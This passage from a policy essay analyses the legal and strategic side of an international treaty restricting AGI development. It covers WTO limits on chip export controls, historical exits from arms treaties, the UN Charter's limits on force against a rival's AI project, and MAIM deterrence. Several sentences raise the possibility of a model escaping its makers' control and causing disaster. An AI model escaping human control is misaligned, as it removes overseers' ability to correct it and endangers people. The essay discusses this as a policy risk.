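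The hardest case would be a country that had done nothing wrong. Suppose Brazil declined to join the AI treaty, and the United States refused to sell chips to a Brazilian company running a commercial service, as the MIRI draft would require. The United States would have trouble showing either that the chips were for a military customer or that there was an emergency in its relations with Brazil. Article XXI also protects action that members take under their UN Charter obligations to maintain peace, so a binding Security Council resolution would solve the problem if no permanent member vetoed it. WTO members could also vote for a waiver. In 2003 they granted one for restrictions on trading diamonds with countries outside the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to keep diamonds from funding rebel wars. This is a close precedent for a ban on trade with outsiders, although diamonds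 are much less important to a modern economy than chips.

If the United States lost a trade case at the WTO, it could probably avoid the consequences there. National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* pointed out that it could negate an adverse ruling by appealing. The Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear appeals since 2019, so an appealed ruling stays unresolved. The United States also replied to China in December 2022 that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security.

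But China could retaliate without a ruling. In December 2024, after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military uses. It later eased some of those restrictions as part of a wider truce. An American violation of trade law would not, however, entitle China to leave the AI treaty.

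## What happened when states left earlier arms agreements?

In the eight main cases since the 1930s, no state clearly prevented an arms race by leaving an arms agreement, suspending it or breaking it in secret. Few were trying to, since some wanted to catch up with a stronger rival and others were responding to a violation or a threat from a country outside the agreement. The main exception is the American exit from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Trump presented it as a way to stop Iran from getting a bomb, but Iran came much closer to one afterwards.

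| Case | What the state did | Warning it gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | Lawful withdrawal | Two years, from December 1934 |
| Soviet Union, Biological Weapons Convention | Concealed breach | None |
| North Korea, NPT | Breach, then withdrawal on disputed notice | One day, by its own account, instead of three months |
| United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Lawful withdrawal | Six months, from December 2001 |
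| United States, Iran nuclear deal | Dropped a political commitment | None, though sanctions returned in stages |
| United States, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Suspension, then withdrawal under the exit clause | Six months, from February 2019 |
| Russia, New START | Suspension of doubtful legality | None |
| Five European states, landmine ban | Lawful withdrawal | Six months, from mid-2025 |

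### Japan refuses to stay second

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed the United States and Britain each. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited smaller warships. In January 1934 Japan's navy minister told parliament that defence required parity and that Japan would demand new ratios within the year, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Parity Demanded* (1934). Talks in London failed, and in December Japan gave notice under Article 23 to end the Washington treaty. That treaty and the London limits both expired at the end of 1936.

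The best defence of Japan is that it left lawfully, after a long warning, because it would not accept permanent inferiority. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito wrote that Japan wanted to end the naval ratios and abolish or strictly limit "aggressive" warships. He denied any plan for "naval aggrandisement". In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1934), accepted Japan's right to leave but argued that countries needed equal security, which did not require equal fleets. The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) called Japan's talk of disarmament "disingenuous to the point of hypocrisy", because the treaty already provided for a conference that could have agreed lower limits.

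Japan's conduct supports the critics. Its designers had begun work on the battleship Yamato in 1934, and construction started in 1937. At about 64,000 tons, the ship was far above the treaty's limit of 35,000. The United States, Britain and France had meanwhile agreed on new limits that they could exceed if an outsider did, and in 1938 they raised those limits. In 1940 Congress authorised expanding the American navy by about 70%. Japan had left the treaty to catch up, but its naval planners expected its navy to fall from roughly 70% of American strength in 1941 to 30% by 1944, which gave them a reason to attack early.

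R Street concludes instead that years of building to treaty limits left the other navies unprepared for a rival that had dropped those limits. However, Japan remained bound for two years after giving notice, and the United States had not built all the ships the treaties allowed. Congress authorised a fleet of full treaty size only in March 1934, and its reluctance to pay for ships probably held the navy back at least as much as the treaties did.

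Japan was already dangerous before it withdrew from naval arms control. An American official pointed out in a U.S. State Department telegram that Japan had a legal right to leave, but had acted illegally by violating the Nine-Power Treaty, which protected China's independence.

### Cheating in secret, and cheating before leaving

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and, according to R Street, immediately began developing biological weapons in secret on a massive scale. It never announced that it was abandoning the treaty. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. They pressed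 Mikhail Gorbachev about it mostly in private, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

A secret breach has no real legal defence, but some of the people involved thought they had a reason. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that he had believed the United States had one too until he toured American sites in 1991 and found nothing. If his superiors also believed it, they were responding to an arms race that did not exist. Inspections might have corrected the mistake, so they can be useful even when they find no violations.

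R Street argues that the Biological Weapons Convention restrained only the countries that obeyed it. That is true of its legal effect, but President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. The United States had decided it did not need these weapons, so it did not regret giving them up when the Soviet Union cheated. A government that gave up AGI would be far more likely to regret it if another country cheated.

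North Korea cheated on the NPT before openly leaving it. It joined in 1985 to get Soviet nuclear help, and when inspectors arrived, they found discrepancies in its account of its nuclear material. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two more sites. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal the next month, then suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. The talks that followed produced the Agreed Framework of 1994 (du Preez and Potter, 2003, *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*), under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors.

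That deal collapsed in 2002 after reports that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea declared an "automatic and immediate" withdrawal from the NPT, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003) gives its reasons, chiefly that President George W. Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and made it a target for pre-emptive attack. Bunn and Timerbaev objected that if North Korea was relying on its 1993 notice, it also had to rely on the reasons in that notice, which could not have included anything Bush did as president.

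The response to North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak. China and Russia blocked the Security Council from issuing a critical statement, according to the Acronym Institute. North Korea said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons, but tested one in October 2006. The best defence of its withdrawal is that it feared an American invasion like the one in Iraq, and its government has survived. However, it was hiding nuclear work long before Bush took office.

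The exit did not start the regional race that many people feared. Du Preez and Potter thought South Korea and Japan were unlikely to build their own bombs soon, because American nuclear weapons already protected them, and neither country has built one.

### Leaving to deal with someone else

The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither superpower would attack if it could not block the other's retaliation. When Bush gave notice of US withdrawal in December 2001, he described a threat from terrorists and "rogue states", and called the new relationship with Russia "hopeful and constructive". The United States invoked the treaty's supreme-interests clause in its diplomatic notes, which are reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*.

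Vladimir Putin replied the same day in a statement that Lavrov (2001) sent to the UN in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*. Putin acknowledged the American right to leave but called the decision "mistaken". He said the decision did not threaten Russia because Russia could already overcome missile defences. He asked for binding cuts in warheads, and in May 2002 the two presidents signed a treaty that included cuts.

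For several years the decision to withdraw looked fairly good. American and Russian arsenals kept shrinking, and in 2017 North Korea tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland, so the threat Bush described was real. The critics' case grew stronger in 2018, when Putin unveiled several weapons meant to evade missile defences and presented them as an answer to the American withdrawal. He might have wanted them anyway, and by then the two countries had many other quarrels, so it is hard to say how much the withdrawal contributed.

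The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated 2,692 American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States later accused Russia of a material breach for deploying a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729. In February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave notice that it would withdraw, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019). It left under the treaty's ordinary exit clause, the American Society of International Law reports. It therefore did not have to prove the breach to leave.

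Russia denied violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. America's allies accepted the evidence that it had, and NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) called it unsustainable for the United States to obey the treaty while Russia did not. This is a strong defence of the American withdrawal. *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* (2019) added that American missile programmes were still at an early stage because the United States had complied. It had not begun the research that the treaty allowed until 2017.

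In *Statement from Daryl G. Kimball, executive director* (2019), Kimball agreed that the Russian violation was unacceptable but objected that leaving the treaty would not remove any 9M729 missiles. He was right about that, but the United States left partly to answer Russia's violation and partly to compete with China, which had never joined the treaty and had deployed large numbers of missiles in the range it banned. On the day of the withdrawal, Esper told reporters that he would like to place new American missiles in Asia, and Trump said that "we always have to be in the lead".

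A slow arms race followed. Putin promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there, but NATO governments dismissed the offer because Russia had already deployed some. In 2024 the US Army took its new Typhon launcher to the Philippines. Russia ended its moratorium in August 2025, as Liang (2025) reports in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. By then Russia was mass-producing another missile, the Oreshnik, and Germany wanted to buy Typhon launchers.

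### Leaving the Iran deal to stop a bomb

The Obama administration told Congress that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a set of political commitments, and no government had signed it. Because it was not a treaty, Trump could leave in May 2018 without giving notice or showing that Iran had cheated, although lawyers disagreed about whether the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal created separate duties. His administration restored American sanctions in two stages, after 90 and 180 days.

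Trump objected that important limits in the deal would expire within ten to fifteen years, and that it ignored Iran's missiles and support for armed groups abroad. On this view, the deal only postponed an Iranian bomb, and it was better to apply pressure while Iran was weak. Documents that Israel had taken from Tehran gave this argument some support by showing that Iran had kept detailed records of past weapons work. The British, French and German governments replied that the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. If the United States left, Iran might stop observing limits that still had years to run, which would bring forward the problem that worried Trump.

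Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then exceeded them step by step. The deal had capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%. In 2021 Iran reached 60%, and enriching to that level takes most of the work needed to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons. American estimates of how long Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb fell from about a year to a week or two.

Iran chose each of those steps, and a better American policy after 2018 might have prevented some of them. But the American withdrawal did not achieve its own aims, and in 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Leaving also weakened Washington's position under the deal's procedures. When the United States tried to restore UN sanctions in 2020, thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members opposed it, mainly on the ground that it had left the deal.

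### Suspension and the end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Putin said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Moscow also said it would not resume participation until the United States stopped supporting Ukraine.

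Aid to Ukraine was a poor legal ground for Russia to suspend New START, since the aid did not violate the treaty. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension, and the United States called the suspension invalid. The United States then withheld its own data as a countermeasure. In Russia's favour, inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits when it could have withdrawn completely.

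Russia mostly kept that promise. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes State Department findings that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale, although it may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024. American intelligence reached this judgement without inspectors. Fairly weak monitoring was enough because the gain from cheating (G in the compliance condition) was small. A few dozen more warheads would not have let Russia escape retaliation.

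New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the one extension it allowed. Its expiry was neither a breach nor a withdrawal. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, and Trump called it a "good idea" but never formally answered, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The United States defended letting the treaty lapse by arguing that it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did not cover China. China's arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection that it will reach 1,500 warheads by 2035.

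Critics reply that Trump gave up limits on Russia without getting any on China. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that no arms control negotiations were under way with either country in December. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States in an arms race.

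So far, neither Russia nor the United States has raced to expand its arsenal. Russia says it will stay within the old limits as long as the United States does. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* reports that the US Air Force says it is ready to put more warheads on its land-based missiles if ordered. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both arsenals could nearly double. Crews could load bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads to all the submarines would take many months.

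In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to discuss nuclear risks but took no steps towards limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump told Fox News that when the United States asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, China asks whether the United States will give up 2,000 of its own in return. Like Japan in 1934, China does not want a freeze that would keep it behind.

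### Leaving before a war starts

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in mid-2025 that they were leaving the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Poland's exit, the last, was due in February 2026. All five gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Russia had never joined the ban and has the world's largest stockpile of these mines, so the five were preparing to defend against an invasion more than they were entering an arms race.

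*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) argues that mines are militarily useful because they slow an attacker and force it into places where defenders can fire on it. Russian minefields, for example, helped to blunt Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. The Baltic states plan to lay anti-personnel mines only if fighting starts. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the withdrawals put civilians at long-term risk. Self-destructing mines can reduce that danger, but some fail to destroy themselves.

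For an AI treaty, the timing of these withdrawals matters more than the weapon involved. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a country that is at war when its notice period ends must stay in until the war is over. This rule kept Ukraine from leaving, so in July 2025 it tried to suspend the treaty instead. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other parties rejected the suspension but expressed only "regret" at the five lawful withdrawals. Delval and Rogers think Ukraine's difficulty helps explain why its neighbours left while they still could. An AI treaty that barred withdrawal during an emergency might likewise lose nervous members at the first sign of one.

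It is too early to judge the effect on Russia. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

### Did leaving ever prevent a race?

The case closest to a success is North Korea's 1993 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it announced but did not complete. Its notice led to a deal that froze its plutonium production for about eight years, longer than any restraint that followed from an actual exit in these cases. A notice period can help in this way because it gives the other side a deadline for negotiating. But the case is an awkward precedent, because the country that threatened to leave was the one under suspicion, and it received fuel oil for staying.

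Staying in a treaty and applying pressure has also had mixed results. It eventually worked with the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, but years of American complaints about Russia's 9M729 missile achieved nothing, probably because Putin was less interested in further agreements with the United States than Gorbachev had been.

How lawfully a state left an agreement seems to have affected other governments' reactions more than it affected the arms competition. Japan followed the naval treaties' rules for withdrawal and then built the largest battleships in history. Russia's suspension of New START had a weak legal basis, yet its arsenal hardly changed.

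These eight cases are too few to show whether leaving an agreement causes an arms race. Governments tend to leave when relations are already bad, and bad relations also lead them to arm. Russia might have deployed just as many missiles if the INF Treaty had survived, and Iran might have expanded enrichment anyway once the nuclear deal's limits expired. Looking only at exits also introduces bias, because historians might never hear of a private threat to leave that frightened a rival into complying.

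### What carries over to AGI

The United States lost interest in the INF Treaty and New START partly because neither covered China. An AI treaty between the United States and China would have the same weakness if a third country could build advanced AI. This is the best argument for denying AI chips to countries outside the treaty, as the MIRI draft would. Japan's exit also suggests that a treaty should not keep one great power in second place indefinitely. Negotiators could agree in advance on a date when the limits become equal.

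The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AGI is that nuclear rivals could survive a period of cheating. Russia had the 9M729 missile for years, and the United States could still have destroyed Russia at any time. That gave Washington time to collect evidence, persuade its allies and wait out a notice period. If the first AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage, a victim of cheating might not be able to recover. Past experience may therefore make tolerating a violation look safer than it would be. It may do the same for leaving an agreement, because a state that left to build AGI could alarm its rival far more than one that left to build missiles.

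Training an AI model can also take less time than building a battleship. The Yamato took about four years to build, twice as long as the notice Japan gave, so other navies had time to respond. After giving notice under the MIRI draft, a state acting in bad faith could use a few hundred chips to finish four forbidden training runs, one after another, before its withdrawal took effect.

Allies may also find it harder to stay out of an AI race. South Korea and Japan could tolerate a nuclear-armed North Korea because the United States promised to retaliate on their behalf. No equivalent promise about AGI is obvious, especially if the danger is that a rival's system might escape its makers' control.

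## Could force be used to stop a rival's AGI project?

A state could probably damage a rival's AGI project by force, but it could rarely do so lawfully, and the project might recover. Such an attack would most directly break the UN Charter, which binds almost every country.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state. The Security Council can authorise force under Article 42, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state may also defend an ally that asks for help. A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Council immediately, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that this state bears the burden of justifying it. Force is also lawful if the government of the territory consents to it.

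Read literally, Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence only after an armed attack occurs. The United States and many other countries think a state may also act against an imminent attack. The usual test for imminence comes from the case of the Caroline, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces crossed the border and destroyed it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

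Lawyers call action that meets this test anticipatory self-defence. Preventive self-defence would also let a state attack a danger that is still developing, such as a rival's unfinished weapon. "Pre-emption" can mean either. President George W. Bush's 2002 security strategy argued for adapting the idea of imminence to enemies who might strike without warning. But according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, the United States has never adopted preventive self-defence as a legal doctrine, and most states and experts reject it.

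### Why an unfinished AI system fits badly

Suppose the warehouse in western China does hold several hundred chips, and they are training a forbidden model. China has broken the AI treaty, but it hasn't attacked anyone, and it may not have decided what to do with the model. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, concludes that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack. They were considering present-day AI research, not superintelligence, but a project to build something more dangerous would still be research.

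The law on nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to hold that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat of force. If possessing a nuclear bomb does not by itself entitle other states to attack, then still developing AGI hardly could.

A training run that lasts 90 days also leaves time to deliberate and to try other means, including sanctions and countermeasures. But by the time an attack using the finished system was imminent, its owner might have copied it to many sites or used it to strengthen its defences, so the Caroline test could rule out force until it was no longer useful.

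Loss of control is harder still to fit into Article 51. If a Chinese model escaped and caused a disaster in the United States, China would not have attacked the United States, and perhaps nobody would have. A plea of necessity could not justify force either, because necessity never excuses the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. The ban on aggression is the standard example.

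### The case for a looser test

The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a memo by its legal adviser defending the American war on Iran, makes the fullest recent government case for a looser test. It argues that a state need not wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the last effective chance to stop it may come before the weapon exists. A government judging whether an attack is imminent should consider whether it will have another chance to act, how destructive the weapon is, and how the other state has behaved. Secret development makes the danger greater because the victim may get no warning.

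The memo takes some of these factors from principles the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem published in 2012. Bethlehem was writing about armed groups such as terrorists, who have generally already shown that they mean to attack.

Much of the argument carries over to AI. The possible harm is enormous, a project could be secret, and once someone has copied a dangerous model, air strikes might not destroy every copy. But nobody knows when the last opportunity to stop a project would come. Israel described its June 2025 attack on Iran as the last window of opportunity to stop an Iranian bomb, but it attacked again eight months later. Experts can't say how much training would produce a dangerous AI system, so a government could make the same claim about almost any large training run.

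Any state could also invoke a looser rule. Because the United States leads in AI, China would have the stronger case for fearing that it would soon be too late to act. A rule that let the United States bomb a warehouse in western China would let China bomb data centres in Texas. American officials who favour a looser rule should have to say whether they accept that.

Some lawyers have considered whether ordinary rules can stop a state from protecting itself against an existential threat, a question another Just Security article discusses. In 1996, the International Court of Justice gave slight support to the view that they can't, when it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would always be unlawful if a state's survival was at stake. But the Court was considering which weapons a state may use once it is defending itself, not how early it may start. A looser test for when self-defence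 may begin would be more defensible if it required evidence of hostile intent as well as capability, but that would exclude most AI projects, including reckless ones.

### What Article XII would permit

Scher and colleagues try to settle in advance whether force is allowed in Article XII of the MIRI draft, which permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. They write that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" to prevent superintelligence, so a party may take these "Protective Actions" against anyone who is already doing forbidden work or "imminently intends" to begin it. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, but in an emergency a party can skip milder steps such as sanctions.

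In the draft, "imminently" applies to an intention to start research or training, rather than to an attack as in the Caroline test. Because the draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, a fairly modest training run could expose a country to an air strike.

Article XII includes some sensible restraints. An attacker may not annex territory, change the regime or pursue broader military aims. It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and when it will stop, and it must stop if the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended. Similar treaties leave the threat of force implicit, but Scher and colleagues spelled it out, along with its limits, because they think clear consequences deter better and clear limits are harder to abuse.

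The clause applies equally to countries that have never joined. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, defends this by arguing that saving the human race would justify limited military action, or even war if the holdout chose to escalate. That may be a good moral argument, but it has three legal problems.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state consents. If Brazil never joined the agreement, for example, the members could not take away Brazil's protection under the UN Charter by agreeing among themselves that Brazil was dangerous.

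Even between members, Article 103 of the UN Charter makes Charter duties prevail over duties under other treaties. The best reply is that members consent in advance to limited attacks on their own territory. There are somewhat similar precedents. The African Union's founding treaty allows the Union to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, but only after a collective decision, whereas Article XII lets one state decide alone. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey take action to preserve Cyprus's constitution. Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether it permitted force at all. Even if members had consented in advance, a government facing an imminent attack would surely withdraw its consent.

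The third problem could be the most damaging. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it, and Article 44(5) does not allow the harmless parts to remain in force. If Article XII authorised aggression, the chip register, the inspections and the training limits could all be void too. A court would probably avoid this by reading the clause narrowly, as confirming whatever right of self-defence states already have. The drafters could easily make that reading safer by adding that nothing in the agreement permits force contrary to the Charter, though this would remove most of what Article XII appears to add.

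The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite don't solve these problems. Stuxnet (a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges), the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025 show that powerful states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that the attacks were lawful. The draft cites UN sanctions on North Korea to support the rule that a state stays exposed after leaving the treaty, but the Security Council imposed those sanctions using a power that individual states do not have.

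The Security Council could also authorise force against a project in a third country if the United States and China agreed that it had to stop and no other permanent member used its veto. This lawful route is closed when the United States or China is itself the suspect, because either can veto the resolution.

### A promise not to retaliate

Under Article XII, parties also promise not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as a provocation, and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. This promise could be useful even if the rest of the article authorised nothing.

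Suppose the United States sabotaged a secret data centre in a country friendly to China. Beijing might treat this as an attack on its partner and respond. Under the promise, the United States would publish its aims and evidence, which would give China a reason to hold back that it could explain at home. The promise would not bind the attacked country if that country had not joined it, nor would it make an unlawful attack lawful. But much of the danger in such a crisis would come from the other great power, so even a political commitment might be worth having.

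The promise is much less likely to hold if the United States attacks China. It covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, and China would deny that the attack met them. The Executive Council would review the attack, but the United States could veto a finding against itself. China would not get the impartial review it had been promised, and it would still have missiles to retaliate with.

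Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it was obtained by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. If Washington threatened to bomb Brazil's data centres unless it signed, Brazil's agreement would be legally void, and a later Brazilian government could say so. Threatening to withhold chips would not void the treaty. When states negotiated the Vienna Convention, some wanted Article 52 to cover economic pressure, but the conference only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. Anyone who wants a durable AI treaty therefore has a practical reason to bargain over access to chips rather than threaten force.

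### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten to sabotage rivals' AGI projects whether or not a treaty allows it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to disable a rival's project before it reaches superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, the state may be destroyed, and if the rival keeps control, it may become strong enough to dominate everyone else. The state can probably disable the project, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Each side knows this, so neither openly tries to win. They think this is already the situation between the great powers, and that it could restrain them without long treaty negotiations.

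"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a ladder of responses, from spying through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends that governments explain the ladder to each other, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. It also advises against burying data centres to protect them, following the logic of the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences.

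Hendrycks and colleagues regard a moratorium as ineffective unless it is backed by force, but they do not address a legal problem with their own plan. The UN Charter prohibits threats as well as attacks, and the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A declared policy of bombing data centres to stop research would therefore probably break Article 2(4) even if no attack followed. The plan also relies on threats to get access for inspectors. If those were threats of unlawful force, Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties could void any resulting treaty.

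### Would the threat work?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can usually see it coming, tell who launched it and still hit back. But AI advances gradually, so a state that trains slightly larger models every few months may never do anything that clearly calls for an attack, and its rival may not be able to tell how capable the latest model is. Sabotage might also fail, or provoke a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American superintelligence than a nuclear response.

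MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the plan is circular. A state needs inspections to know when its rival has crossed the line, but it is supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening to attack when the rival crosses it. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would be enough. Developers save their work as they train, so they can return to an earlier version, and even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects without stopping either. A state that wanted to stop its rival might then have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which would turn a plan to block one project into a general threat of war.

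Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They do propose drawing a line at AI that carries out AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis of MIRI had objected that such a process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. They add that vague threats can also deter, since nobody has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. They also argue that sabotage that only delayed a project would still be useful, because it would force the developer to spend time and money on protection.

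The first reply is partly right, since a race without any understanding about sabotage might well be worse. But vagueness works for the power grid because taking it down would be obvious, whereas fully automated AI research might look from outside much like the heavily automated research that companies already do. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that seeking dominance through superintelligence could be "considered an act of war", which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. Norms may change, but a prediction that they will does not meet Article 51's current requirement of an armed attack.

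Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the argument, taking China as the state that is behind.

| Premise | Delaney's probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
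| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | About 25% |

Delaney puts the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more at 25%. Under Delaney's own definition of the second premise, however, the chance of such a delay is already 42%, and 25% is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States then backs down. That leaves about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, the case most likely to end in a major war. These are one researcher's guesses, and small changes to them affect the result considerably. Adding ten percentage points to each premise raises the final figure to 39%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15%. Still, a policy that succeeds a quarter of the time and risks a great-power war one time in six is not an obvious substitute for a treaty.

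Deterrence and treaties may work better together. MIRI's essay recommends drawing the line earlier, at something outsiders can monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering too many of them in one place. Inspectors would count the same things under an AI treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a route to verification and "legitimately enforceable agreements". A threat is more believable, and less likely to start a war by mistake, when both governments have agreed what would trigger it.

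### Sabotage below the level of force

Some attacks on an AI project would not break the ban on force. Corn and Jensen think most cyber operations don't amount to a use of force, including ones that corrupt a rival's training data. Many lawyers believe Stuxnet did because it destroyed equipment, but Corn and Jensen note that no state had claimed this.

Below the threshold, the main restriction is the rule against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen argue that an operation's lawfulness under this rule depends on its purpose. Quietly setting back a research project might be lawful, whereas sabotage meant to dictate China's policy might not. Stopping a country from ever building AGI looks much more like dictating its policy. Some governments also hold that damaging computers on another state's territory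 violates its sovereignty even without coercion, though Britain has doubted that such a separate rule exists.

The steps on the MAIM ladder would therefore stand roughly as follows if nobody had attacked first and the Security Council had authorised nothing.

| Step | Likely position in international law |
| --- | --- |
| Spying | No general ban, though it breaks the target's own laws |
| Covert sabotage | Usually below the level of force, but possibly unlawful intervention |
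| Open cyberattack | Depends on the damage; physical destruction may well count as force |
| Strikes on data centres | Unlawful force |
| Wider hostilities | Unlawful force, and harder to defend as proportionate |

An AI treaty would change the second row most. If China had broken the treaty, limited sabotage that did not amount to force might qualify as a countermeasure, if it was aimed at compliance and reversible where possible. This is an advantage of having a treaty, because without one China would owe nobody a duty to stop. But covert sabotage is hard to reconcile with the duty to first call on China to comply and offer to negotiate. If China could not tell who was responsible, it might also blame the wrong country.

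### From Osirak to Iran

The closest precedents for bombing an AI project are attacks on nuclear programmes. In June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Just Security quotes the American explanation that a state's capacity to destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force".

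Israel's defenders say the raid kept Iraq from getting a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that it did the opposite, because the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret programme with far more money and staff. Ending that programme took a war and years of intrusive inspections.

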